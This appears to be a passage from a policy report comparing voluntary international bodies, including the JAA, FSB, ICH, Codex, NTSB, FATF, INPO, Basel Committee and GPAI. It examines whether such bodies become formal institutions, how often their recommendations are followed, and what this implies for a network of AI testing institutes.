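Political scientists call this change agencification. Levi-Faur's *Regulatory networks and regulatory agencification* describes two ways it happens. An agency may replace a network of national regulators, as EASA and the financial authorities did, or it may compete with networks and often end up creating, employing and controlling them. The second pattern helps explain why the change can look smaller to participants than on paper. The same national experts may attend similar meetings, but an agency now sets the agenda.

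*Network governance and multi-level delegation* traces the networks to governments giving powers to the EU and, at the same time, to independent regulators at home, which created a need to coordinate those regulators. This suggests that European networks start with an advantage over most international networks, because their members already regulate companies under partly shared law and a legislature can give the networks more power.

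Access to a legislature does not guarantee that a voluntary network will become a formal agency. In 2007 the European Commission proposed agencies for both telecoms and energy, where national regulators already met in European networks. In 2009 the EU created an energy agency with some power to decide cross-border matters. The same year, governments and the European Parliament rejected the telecoms agency because they feared too much centralisation. They instead created the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), a formal version of the existing network with a small support office.

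Levi-Faur's work therefore shows that several European networks have turned into agencies, but it does not give a probability that a network elsewhere will do so. Even within Europe, networks have survived alongside the agencies, and some have stayed voluntary while others acquired staff and powers.

### The Financial Stability Board

The finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of 7 created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, to bring together national authorities, the IMF, the World Bank and the committees that write financial standards. The Forum did not belong to a legislature. It could discuss risks and recommend responses, and had a small secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel.

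The 2008 crisis exposed weak coordination and made the Group of 7 look too small. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, called for the Forum to admit more emerging economies. In April 2009 they relaunched it in London as the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with a wider membership and a stronger mandate. The FSB received a charter later that year but gained legal personality only in January 2013, when it became an association under Swiss law.

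The crisis changed the name and membership in five months, but the FSB took almost four more years to acquire a legal identity. It still cannot bind its members. They commit to applying international standards and undergoing peer review, but by its own terms the charter creates no legal rights or obligations. The FSB's work becomes enforceable when national authorities or the EU write it into their own rules. Many did this with the extra capital requirements for the world's largest banks, which the FSB developed with the Basel Committee, the main standard-setter for banking.

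The Forum's history complicates the idea that a crisis produces binding institutions. Governments created it as a voluntary body in response to the Asian crisis and made it bigger and more formal in response to a much larger one, but they did not give it authority over themselves either time.

### Drug regulation: the ICH

The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) began in 1990 without any comparable emergency. Drug companies often had to repeat tests to sell the same medicine in Europe, Japan and the United States. Regulators and industry associations from the three markets met in Brussels and set up the conference to agree on technical requirements. It could publish guidelines on matters such as how to run a clinical trial or how long to test a drug's stability in storage.

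Experts from regulators and industry draft each ICH guideline, but the regulators adopt it and put it into effect under their own laws. In the United States this can mean publishing it as guidance, which lets a company use another approach that meets the legal requirements. Companies still have a strong reason to follow the guidelines, because the same data can support applications in several large markets. In 2000 the ICH also agreed on a common format for application dossiers.

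By the 2010s, drug development had spread well beyond the three founding regions, and regulators elsewhere were already using the guidelines without a full say in writing them. The founding members pushed for a wider body with clearer rules. In October 2015 they turned the conference into an association under Swiss law and renamed it the International Council for Harmonisation.

The ICH has a general assembly, a management committee and membership rules. A regulator that wants to join must already apply three basic guidelines, on clinical trials, stability testing and the manufacture of active ingredients. China's drug regulator joined in 2017. But the ICH cannot approve a drug, inspect a factory or fine anyone. It took 25 years to gain a formal structure, and the regulators gave up almost none of their authority. This is roughly what the theory predicts when members mainly need a common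 format.

### Food standards: how the Codex gained legal force

The Codex Alimentarius is a collection of international food standards. In the early 1960s, two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, set up the commission that writes it. The commission could recommend, for example, how much of a veterinary drug might safely remain in meat. Governments could adopt the limit, change it or ignore it.

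The legal effect of Codex standards changed greatly in January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) came into being with an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health measures. The commission's own legal authority did not change. Food exporters, including the United States, had pushed for the agreement because they suspected other countries of using health rules to keep out imports. The agreement directs members to base their food safety rules on international standards where these exist, and names the Codex as the source. A rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed to comply with the agreement, while a stricter rule needs scientific support.

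Delegates to the Codex commission understood that the trade agreement had given their standards legal weight. In 1991 they had refused to adopt limits for growth hormones in beef. In July 1995, six months after the agreement came into force, they adopted limits for five hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The EU banned beef from cattle treated with these hormones, and the vote exposed that ban to a legal challenge.

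The United States and Canada brought WTO cases against the EU's ban and won. In the final ruling, in 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a country may base its rules on an international standard without conforming to it, and may choose a higher level of protection, so the Codex limits did not simply become law. The EU lost because it had not supported its ban with an adequate risk assessment. When it kept the ban, WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs on $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada on C$11.3 million.

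The EU still didn't lift the ban. In 2009 it reached a settlement with the United States that gave American farmers a larger duty-free quota for beef produced without the hormones. Once the standard had hardened, the EU therefore had to make trade concessions to depart from it, and as a rich market it was willing to do so. Producers in a smaller economy might have found the same pressure much harder to resist.

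The Codex commission's standards took about three decades to gain this force, and the commission received no inspectors or courts. Its work became more contentious, which is consistent with Shaffer and Pollack's argument about voluntary standards that have legal consequences. In 2012 the commission adopted limits for ractopamine, another growth promoter, by only 69 votes to 67.

### Three that never became formal institutions

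The EU's open method of coordination shows that a voluntary process can stay voluntary even within an institution that has a powerful legislature. EU leaders named the method in Lisbon in March 2000, although they had already used something similar for employment policy. Governments agreed on guidelines and indicators, wrote national plans and reviewed each other's progress. They could criticise a country that missed its targets but not penalise it.

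The results were often disappointing. In 2002, for example, EU leaders set a target to raise research spending to 3 per cent of GDP by 2010, but it rose only from about 1.8 per cent in 2000 to about 2 per cent. In 2004 a group under Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, proposed ranking the countries publicly to shame those that fell behind, but the 2005 relaunch of the strategy left this out. From 2011 the EU moved much of the coordination into an annual review of economic policy, whose binding parts mostly concern public finances.

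The main obstacle was that governments had chosen open coordination for subjects they did not want to hand over to the EU. The treaties gave the EU limited powers over employment and social policy, and in some areas ruled out harmonising national laws. Schout compared the JAA's work to open coordination. Both relied on peer review and learning among national experts, but the JAA's standards concerned products that crossed borders in a market the EU already had power to regulate.

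The Nuclear Security Summits depended much more on one government. President Obama called the first in Washington in 2010 to keep nuclear material from terrorists. Later summits were held in Seoul, The Hague and Washington again, the last in 2016. Leaders signed non-binding communiqués and brought individual pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts". Groups of countries could also make joint pledges, called "gift baskets".

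Many of the pledges were substantial. By the US government's count, more than a dozen countries disposed of all their highly enriched uranium during these years. The summits also encouraged governments to ratify a 2005 amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material. The amendment came into force in May 2016, a month after the last summit.

The nuclear security summits did not produce a permanent body. Russia stayed away in 2016, and Obama was about to leave office. The participants passed their action plans to five existing organisations and initiatives, including the International Atomic Energy Agency and Interpol, and set up a contact group of officials. The summits were always meant to be temporary and had produced real changes in six years, so it would be unfair to call this a simple case of stalling. But they show how much a voluntary process can lose when its sponsor leaves.

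The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is the closest of the eight in subject to the AI institutes. Canada and France promoted it from 2018, first as an expert panel on AI, and 15 founding members launched it in June 2020. It had a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and research centres in Montreal and Paris. Its experts worked on topics such as data governance and the future of work. They could publish reports and run pilot projects, but GPAI did not regulate AI or test frontier models for governments.

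By 2024 GPAI had 29 members, and its work overlapped with the OECD's own work on AI. That July, its members and the OECD announced that they would combine the two efforts under the GPAI name, in a partnership of 44 countries. After four years, GPAI gained a more secure place in a treaty-based organisation but no new authority, and the OECD's AI principles are also non-binding. China, the most important AI power outside the group, did not join.

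### Comparing the cases

The table sets out four factors that might explain the different outcomes. The entries are judgements, and some cases fit them poorly.

| Case | Crisis | Legislature or treaty able to confer powers | Market access as a reward | Largest states agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAA | No | Yes, the EU | Yes | Yes, after dispute over the form | Agency that issues binding certificates |
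| EU financial committees | Yes | Yes, the EU | Little, as firms already had access | Mostly | Authorities with limited binding powers |
| Financial Stability Forum | Yes | No | No | Yes | Charter and legal personality |
| ICH | No | Only members' own laws | Yes | Yes | Association without binding powers |
| Codex | No | Yes, the WTO agreement | Yes | On the agreement, not on hormones | Standards with legal force, no new powers for the commission |
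| Open method of coordination | No | Yes, but with limited powers in these fields | No | Only on voluntary coordination | Process absorbed into a wider review |
| Nuclear Security Summits | No | Partly, through an existing treaty | No | Until Russia left | Ended, with work passed to other bodies |
| GPAI | No | No | No | No, as China was outside | Combined with the OECD's AI work |

Binding force appeared in only three of the eight cases, and each time it came from the EU's legislature or the WTO agreement. This is partly true by definition, since a body that cannot compel anyone has to get the power from someone who can. The JAA case shows why an existing legislature helps in practice. The JAA's members and the Commission tried to create the necessary powers through a new treaty, found this too difficult and used the EU's legislature instead. BEREC and the open method show that an existing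 legislature is not enough if governments want to keep control.

A crisis seems mainly to affect how quickly voluntary bodies become formal. After 2008, it took less than two years to replace the EU's financial committees and five months to relaunch the Financial Stability Forum. Without a crisis, the ICH took 25 years to become an association. A crisis is not necessary, however, since the voluntary JAA gained binding successors without one. Crises seem to make governments act on reforms they might otherwise delay, but existing legal powers still limit what those governments can do.

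Market access explains why companies and regulators bother with a standard before anyone can enforce it. Aircraft makers wanted one approval instead of many, and drug companies wanted to use the same data in several markets. The three cases that never became formal institutions had no similar reward. However, the FSB also lacked one and still acquired a charter and legal personality, so market access is not necessary for a body to gain them.

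Agreement among the largest states is the hardest factor to judge. Governments had to agree to create each formal institution, so we learn very little from finding agreement in those cases. Cases where agreement broke down are more informative. The EU kept its hormone ban despite losing the case and facing tariffs, and one of the two largest nuclear powers stopped taking part in the nuclear summits before they ended. A formal rule can add to the consequences of disagreement, but these cases give little reason to think it can remove the disagreement.

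The AI Network's ten members do not share a legislature, but they could agree to set up an association, as the FSB and ICH did, without any of them giving up authority. A method the Network develops could become binding in Europe, where the AI Act already exists, sooner than in all ten members at once. That would resemble what happened to the JAA's standards in 1991, and would carry the same risk that the legal version falls behind the technical one.

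### What famous cases cannot show

These cases are well known partly because something notable happened to them. People who write about aviation safety have more reason to study the JAA, which EASA replaced, than a committee of regulators that met for 15 years, published some guidelines and closed unnoticed. Four of the eight bodies here acquired a formal structure, but this does not mean that half of all voluntary bodies do. Estimating the actual share would require a list of organisations drawn up without regard to their fate, and research on survival rates comes closer to providing an estimate.

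The cases are also not independent. The same financial crisis changed both the EU's financial committees and the Financial Stability Forum, and the same EU institutions replaced those committees and the JAA. GPAI's supporters borrowed from the history of earlier international bodies. Eight cases with this much in common are not enough to separate the effects of four factors, especially when the person filling in the table already knows the results.

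It is also difficult to tell how much the voluntary stage contributed. EASA inherited thousands of detailed standards from the JAA, which surely made its work easier. But the EU was building a single aviation market and might have created an agency anyway. Schout pointed out that, in theory, the Commission could have taken over the JAA's work with the help of a committee instead of an agency. We would need to compare a similar market without a JAA to know whether the voluntary standards caused the formal institution or only supplied its first rulebook.

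Finally, the results depend on when one looks. In 1985 the JAA would have counted as a body that had stayed voluntary for 15 years, and so would the ICH in 2005. The AI Network is about two years old, and the JAA, the Financial Stability Forum and the ICH were all still informal at that age.

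## Agency records: how often recommendations are followed

Whether a voluntary body becomes formal matters less if people follow its advice anyway. Some bodies keep records of how often people follow their advice, or at least appear to. This section covers four of them, none of which can punish anyone for ignoring its recommendations: the US National Transportation Safety Board, the Financial Action Task Force, the nuclear industry's peer reviewers and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

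An advisory body can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but a regulator, insurer, bank or legislature can often penalize those who ignore them. A high rate of compliance may therefore reflect these penalties more than the body's own influence.

### Accident investigators: the National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It has existed since 1967. In 1974 Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation, because the department's own rules might be at fault in an accident.

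When investigators find a problem, the NTSB addresses a recommendation to whoever can best fix it, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or a union. It can do this before the investigation ends. The transportation department must reply in writing within 90 days, but a July order shortens this to 30 days for urgent recommendations (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The agency concerned can promise to adopt the recommendation in full, propose a partial or alternative measure, or decline to act and explain why. Its officials then meet the NTSB at least quarterly, and they must tell the department's leaders about any impasse, including one over the cost of regulation.

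The NTSB classifies each response as acceptable or unacceptable, both while the recommendation is open and when it closes the file. The agency's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* explains that a recipient can also satisfy a recommendation with a different measure that achieves the same aim. Closure usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. Progressive Railroading describes a policy of closing the file as unacceptable after three to five years, unless the recipient is making progress or the issue is important enough to keep open.

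Recipients have implemented 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. AIN's *NTSB* (2007) gave the same percentage. In 2025, the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90 per cent. The NTSB's website gives lower counts for that year, 67 and 9, but almost the same rate.

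The results for federal transport agencies look quite different once the open files are included.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable, 2025 | Closed as unacceptable, 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) | 5 | 0 | 38 |
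| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Other department offices and agencies | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The railroad regulator, the FRA, fully implemented five of the 81 recommendations it received from 2015 to 2024, according to Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), reporters at the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism. That rate, 6 per cent, was the lowest of any regulator in the department, although the FRA has a perfect record if one counts only the files that the NTSB closed in 2025. The FRA told the reporters that it was acting or planning to act on more than 70 per cent of its 102 open recommendations, and that the rest were mostly infeasible or covered by existing rules.

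An agency's plan to follow a recommendation can remain unfulfilled for decades. After a derailment in Kentucky in 1980, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to limit how far a rail could wear down before its owner had to replace it. A 1998 study sponsored by the FRA found that such limits would improve safety, but the agency did not set them. In 2021, three people died when a passenger train derailed in Montana on track that the limits would have required the owner to replace. The NTSB repeated its request in 2023.

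Aviation has a better record, though far from perfect. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues examined 1,396 recommendations that the NTSB had sent the FAA since 2000. Almost a quarter had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a newer recommendation after another crash. The FAA had not refused all of the replaced recommendations, so this figure somewhat overstates its resistance. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, gave them a reasonable explanation for much of the remaining resistance. The NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would save lives, but the FAA has to show that the benefits of a major rule justify its cost.

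In 2025, the NTSB gave up on six recommendations to the FAA, most of which asked for changes to rules or inspection procedures. One would have put all commercial air tours in powered aircraft under a single set of standards. The FAA replied that a new rule on safety management dealt with the problem. The NTSB disagreed but closed the recommendation because the FAA did not intend to do anything more.

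Positive train control is the best-known case of a recommendation that needed a law. The system automatically brakes a train that is about to pass a stop signal or is going too fast. In 1970, after a head-on collision killed four people, the NTSB asked the FRA to study whether it could require such a system. Twenty years later, after preventable accidents had killed 197 people, the NTSB put the system on its list of most wanted safety improvements.

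In October 2007, the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring the system, but it had not become law by 12 September 2008. That day, the driver of a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, missed a stop signal while texting. His train hit a freight train, and 25 people died. President Bush signed the requirement into law a month later.

Even the law took 12 years to get the system finished. It gave the railroads until the end of 2015, but their trade association sued the FRA over its rule and lobbied for more time. Two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to 2018, with further extensions possible until 2020. The railroads finished in 2020, after 38 years of recommendations. The association blamed the complexity and scale of the technology. This is partly fair, as the industry began working on it only in the 1990s and some of it was ready by 2008. But the railroads completed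 the system only after Congress had made it compulsory.

The NTSB's long campaign still helped Congress after Chatsworth, because the agency had already counted the deaths and worked out what the railroads needed to do. The NTSB still works this way. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the transportation secretary acted immediately on the NTSB's first urgent recommendations. The final report, a year later, contained 50 recommendations. In July 2026, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that recipients had to implement all of them. The same month, the NTSB was urging the House and Senate to reconcile two competing bills so that part of its advice would become law, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*.

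Without a new law, recipients outside the federal transport agencies follow recommendations more often than the agencies do. Subtracting the totals in the table from those for all recipients leaves 77 acceptable closures and 5 unacceptable ones in 2025, so 94 per cent were acceptable. A manufacturer faces no fine for ignoring the NTSB, but its customers may leave, its regulator may ground its aircraft and victims may sue it. Many of these recommendations also involve fairly small changes.

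### Money laundering: the Financial Action Task Force

The Group of 7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and FATF later added standards against the financing of terrorism. Under its 40 Recommendations, countries should, for example, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

FATF and its regional partners check each country through a peer review called mutual evaluation. Officials from other countries study the country's laws and then visit for about two weeks. They grade the country on each of the 40 Recommendations and, separately, on how well its system works in practice. Members discuss the draft report, and FATF publishes the final version. A country with poor enough results normally gets a year to improve.

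If a country doesn't improve enough, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can put it on the grey list, which is for countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses by an agreed date under closer monitoring. The black list is for countries that have neither done enough nor cooperated.

Grey-listing works mainly through large international banks, though it does not itself restrict any transaction. These banks hold accounts for banks in smaller countries so those banks can make payments in dollars or euros. If criminal money passes through the accounts, the large bank's regulator may punish the bank. HSBC, for example, agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion in 2012, partly over weak controls on money from Mexico. A bank therefore has a reason to check customers in a listed country more carefully, and to drop them if the checks cost more than the business is worth. European banks have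 less choice, because the EU draws largely on FATF's lists to decide which countries require extra precautions by law.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investment, so they used a machine-learning method to choose which differences to control for.

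In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a smaller effect. They compared flows around the time of listing with the flows they would otherwise have expected, and looked for a sudden change when FATF published its decision. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, about a sixth to a third of Kida and Paetzold's estimate. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, that is a loss of $325 million to $650 million each quarter. Their estimate is smaller partly because they tried to exclude what banks had already done during the evaluation, to isolate the effect of the formal listing.

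Other researchers have found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui review two studies, one of 38 tax havens and one of 126 countries, and neither found a consistent effect on overall financial activity. They argue that annual data can hide a short, sharp response. A third study they review, by Collin and colleagues, gives this argument some support. It used monthly payment records and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments, but it found no consistent change in the payments they sent.

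FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and weak controls may drive investors away even without a list. A drop in investment when the list is published is therefore better evidence of a penalty than a low average over several years. But estimates vary too widely to state the cost to a particular country with confidence.

A government may not need a precise estimate, though. La Trobe University (2024) found that businesses and civil society groups had sometimes used the threat of economic harm to press governments to comply. South Africa's parliament changed several laws in late 2022 to avoid FATF's grey list. FATF still listed the country in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025, after further reforms.

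Part of the penalty also remains after a country leaves the list. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A country that does everything FATF asks may still be penalised for its earlier failures, which weakens the incentive to complete the reforms.

By FATF's own count in 2022, countries had satisfactorily implemented 76 per cent of its standards, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier, but the evaluations found much less success in practice. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argue that listing traps developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance with real economic costs. Lagarda and Verastegui do not claim that grey-listing reduces money laundering. It is easier to check whether a country has passed a law than whether firms obey it, as a field experiment on shell companies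 later showed.

FATF relies on banks to penalize the countries it grey-lists, and that penalty is weakest against the countries where those banks are based. In 2016, its evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies. FATF did not grey-list the United States, and if it had, banks could hardly have stopped dealing in dollars. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, but in 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

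### Nuclear operators: grades that nobody publishes

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They had a selfish reason to help each other, because the public might not tolerate any nuclear plants after another bad accident. They also share the cost of a major accident, since US law can make every operator contribute more than $150 million per reactor if the damage exceeds what the plant's own liability insurance covers.

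About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other plants spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watching the control room, maintenance work and training. The team discusses its findings with the managers, who have to say how they will fix the problems. INPO gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5. Executives see the report and the grade, but the public doesn't. Secrecy makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but it prevents outsiders from calculating how many of INPO's recommendations the plants follow.

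The plants' owners buy much of their property insurance from their own mutual company. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade can cost them money.

A poor score from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can also be embarrassing. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes private meetings at which INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives how one another's plants had scored. The executives of good plants had reason to put pressure on the others, since an accident at a bad plant would hurt them too. This comes close to the decentralised enforcement that Downs and colleagues suspected was often the most effective kind.

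The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO's influence with the power to fine a company or close its plant. For example, INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, changed too little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then found the company's recovery plan inadequate, and in early 1988 INPO's president sent the company a scathing letter about its management. The company's chairman and its president soon left. The plant restarted in 1989.

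The Peach Bottom case can be read two ways. INPO's criticism led to the replacement of the company's top managers, whom the shutdown alone had left in place. But the same criticism had achieved little while the plant was running and earning money, and the NRC's order made ignoring INPO much more expensive.

In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns, and by the 2000s it had fewer than one a year. INPO deserves some of the credit for this improvement, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners in competitive electricity markets had more to gain from keeping their reactors running. These changes happened at the same plants over the same years, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

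The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended the model to other countries in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Its members also review each other's plants in confidence, but they do not share a regulator, an insurer or a system of liability. Chief executives in different countries may also care less about each other's opinions. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO's reviews concentrated on how staff ran a plant and gave little attention to its design or to severe accidents, so a plant with a sea wall that was too low could still have received good marks. After the accident, members agreed to more frequent reviews with a wider scope.

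### Bank capital: the Basel Committee

Central bank governors from the largest Western economies and Japan set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left banks in other countries with losses. The Committee now has members from 28 jurisdictions, counting the EU separately. Its main standards set how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) banks need. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force, but members promise to write the standards into their own rules.

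From the start, the Basel Committee's standards were backed by pressure from countries that controlled access to major banking markets. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard. Other countries had reason to fear that their banks would have to meet it in New York and London, even though those countries had no say in it. The Committee agreed on its first common standard the following year. A 1991 US law added another kind of pressure by making it harder for a foreign bank to open an American branch if its home supervisor did not properly oversee the whole banking group.

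Since 2012 the Committee has also published assessments of its members' rules. A country answers a detailed questionnaire, and experts from other members compare its rules with the standard, estimate how much any differences matter to its banks and discuss them with its officials. The Committee then grades each part of the rules, and the rules overall, as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Several countries amended their rules during their assessments. This is a success for peer review, but it also makes the published grades higher than the original rules would have earned.

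In December 2014 the EU received the second-lowest overall grade. One of the main reasons was that it let banks hold less capital than the standard required against derivatives with certain customers, including many ordinary companies. Nobody could fine the EU or shut its banks out of other markets, and few foreign supervisors would have wanted to. The EU still had the exemption when it revised its rules in 2024.

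The last part of Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, was a harder test because it could cost some large banks a lot. Banks often use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, which can lower the capital they need. The package limits this reduction by requiring a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 per cent of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas put that total at €100 billion and the bank's own models put it at €50 billion, the bank would have to use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, it would need €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion.

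Members agreed on the package in December 2017 and planned to start in January 2022. When the pandemic came, they moved the date to 2023. Several then went their own way:

- The EU applied most of the package from January 2025, but twice postponed the part on trading risks, eventually to January 2027.
- Britain postponed its main start date to January 2027.
- Canada started in 2023, but in 2025 stopped raising the minimum for banks' own models until further notice.
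- US regulators proposed rules in 2023 that would have raised capital requirements for large banks by about 16 per cent overall. After intense opposition from the banks, they promised a milder version. The United States still had no final rule at the start of 2026, more than eight years after the agreement.

European and British officials attributed their delays partly to the United States, because their banks compete with American ones. As in the testing game, their only readily available response was to relax their own rules too, which did little to punish the United States and weakened the standard for everyone. Even so, most members introduced most of the package without any legal duty to do so, and probably few would have chosen the same formulas independently.

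### Why acceptance rates mislead

Recipients accept easy advice more often than hard advice. In 2024 the NTSB asked the US pipeline regulator to issue a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems, and the regulator issued one in March 2025. An aircraft manufacturer revised a maintenance manual within three years of being asked. Both count as successes and may well prevent accidents, but in a simple percentage each has the same weight as the harder recommendation for positive train control.

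A body can raise its adoption rate by making fewer hard recommendations. Suppose recipients adopt 95 per cent of its 80 easy recommendations and 20 per cent of its 20 hard ones. They adopt 76 and 4, so the rate is 80 per cent. If the body drops half of its hard recommendations, recipients adopt 78 out of 90 and the rate rises to 87 per cent, although two important changes no longer happen. An AI safety institute could raise its rate in the same way, by reporting only flaws that developers can fix easily.

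It is difficult to show that a body does this on purpose. The NTSB's list of most wanted improvements favoured changes that recipients could make in reasonable time. The NTSB has retired the list and now highlights a few successes each month (Roggow, 2025, *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*). But it asked for rail wear limits for more than 40 years, and Featherston and colleagues found that it had repeated a 2016 recommendation on flight recorders five times. An agency that cared mainly about the percentage of its recommendations that were followed would have given up on these. The Basel Committee is a clearer case, because the governments that must apply its standards also negotiate them. Its 72.5 per cent minimum was a compromise after European members resisted a higher one.

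The NTSB's 82 per cent covers only closed recommendations, and disputes tend to stay open. Defense Daily reported an analysis of about three dozen backlogged recommendations on which NTSB and FAA officials had met to settle their differences. These were less likely to end satisfactorily than routine ones, so today's open files may do worse than the closed ones did. But counting open files as failures would make the rate too low, since some are only a few months old. It would be best to follow all the recommendations from a given year for a fixed period, such as ten years.

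Even adoption does not prove influence, because the recipient might have made the change anyway. The transportation department allows for this in its procedure, which sets out what agencies should send the NTSB if they have already completed the recommended action. The NTSB does not always accept that earlier action as sufficient. In 2021 it asked the FAA to warn its inspectors about the risks at airlines going through major upheaval, such as a merger. The FAA pointed to a staff broadcast it had sent before the recommendation, but the NTSB rejected this because the broadcast had not covered those risks.

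The most useful figure for a purely voluntary body would be how often recipients adopt expensive recommendations when nobody else is likely to punish them for refusing. None of the four bodies publishes it. The cases here suggest the rate is low, since American railroads did not finish installing train control without a law, the FRA did not limit rail wear, and the EU kept its exemption for derivatives. But these are conspicuous failures, and reporters and assessors have less reason to write about a company that quietly spent a lot of money following good advice.

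## Statistical studies and experiments on voluntary commitments

The case histories covered bodies that someone had a reason to write about, and many of the agency records came from the agencies themselves. Some political scientists have instead listed every organisation of a given kind and checked what happened to each. Others have run experiments that randomly vary one condition to see whether people behave differently.

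### Dead organisations and idle ones

Governments founded 561 formal intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015, according to Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?* and related work. This finding challenged a long-held assumption among scholars of international relations that such organisations rarely die. To count as formal, an organisation needed at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets.

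Nearly half of these deaths were replacements or mergers rather than outright closures. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations, and another 40 merged with other bodies or became part of them. The JAA, whose work passed to EASA, would count as a death on this definition. Members dissolved a further 58 organisations, another 48 faded away, and four reached the end date in their founding treaties. The published breakdown does not account for the remaining seven.

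Organisations were most vulnerable when young. Of the 218 deaths, 47 came within ten years of founding (roughly 8 per cent of all the organisations) and about 111 within twenty (about 20 per cent). The 20 per cent figure is slightly too low, because some of the youngest organisations had not reached twenty by 2015.

In a statistical model of how long organisations last, European organisations were seven times as likely to die as global ones, although the raw death rates were much closer, at 41 per cent for regional organisations in general and 28 per cent for global ones. Organisations with many members lasted longer, but this may be partly because successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them. Outside shocks also mattered a great deal. About 29 per cent of existing organisations died in the 1940s, compared with only 5 per cent in the 1980s.

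Technical and scientific organisations had among the lowest death rates, which is mildly encouraging for the survival of an AI testing body. However, many of the oldest survivors standardise things like postal rates and radio communication, where members mainly need to follow the same rules. AI testing also concerns national security, and security organisations had the highest death rate, though that result was statistically significant only when mergers and successions counted as survival.

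Some kinds of withdrawal hasten an international organisation's death, but the departure of a region's dominant power can also prompt reform or make the organisation more resilient, according to Borzyskowski and Vabulas in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*. Major organisations die much less often than minor ones, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815.

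An organisation can survive without doing much, though. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organisations between 1948 and 2013 that had set out to promote free trade among their members. She counted one as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with each other at least as much as a standard model predicted. The model used the size of the members' economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. She called an organisation a zombie if it met but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the main yearbook of international organisations left it out or listed it as inactive. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

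These percentages appear to count each organisation once for every year, so they describe a typical year better than the final fate of the 70. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, became a zombie in 1994 and was alive again in 2013.

Gray's "zombie" category is the closest statistical equivalent of stalling, but the label depends heavily on trade among an organisation's members. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade among its members, yet it built what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Members of an idle organisation may also trade a lot because of another agreement.

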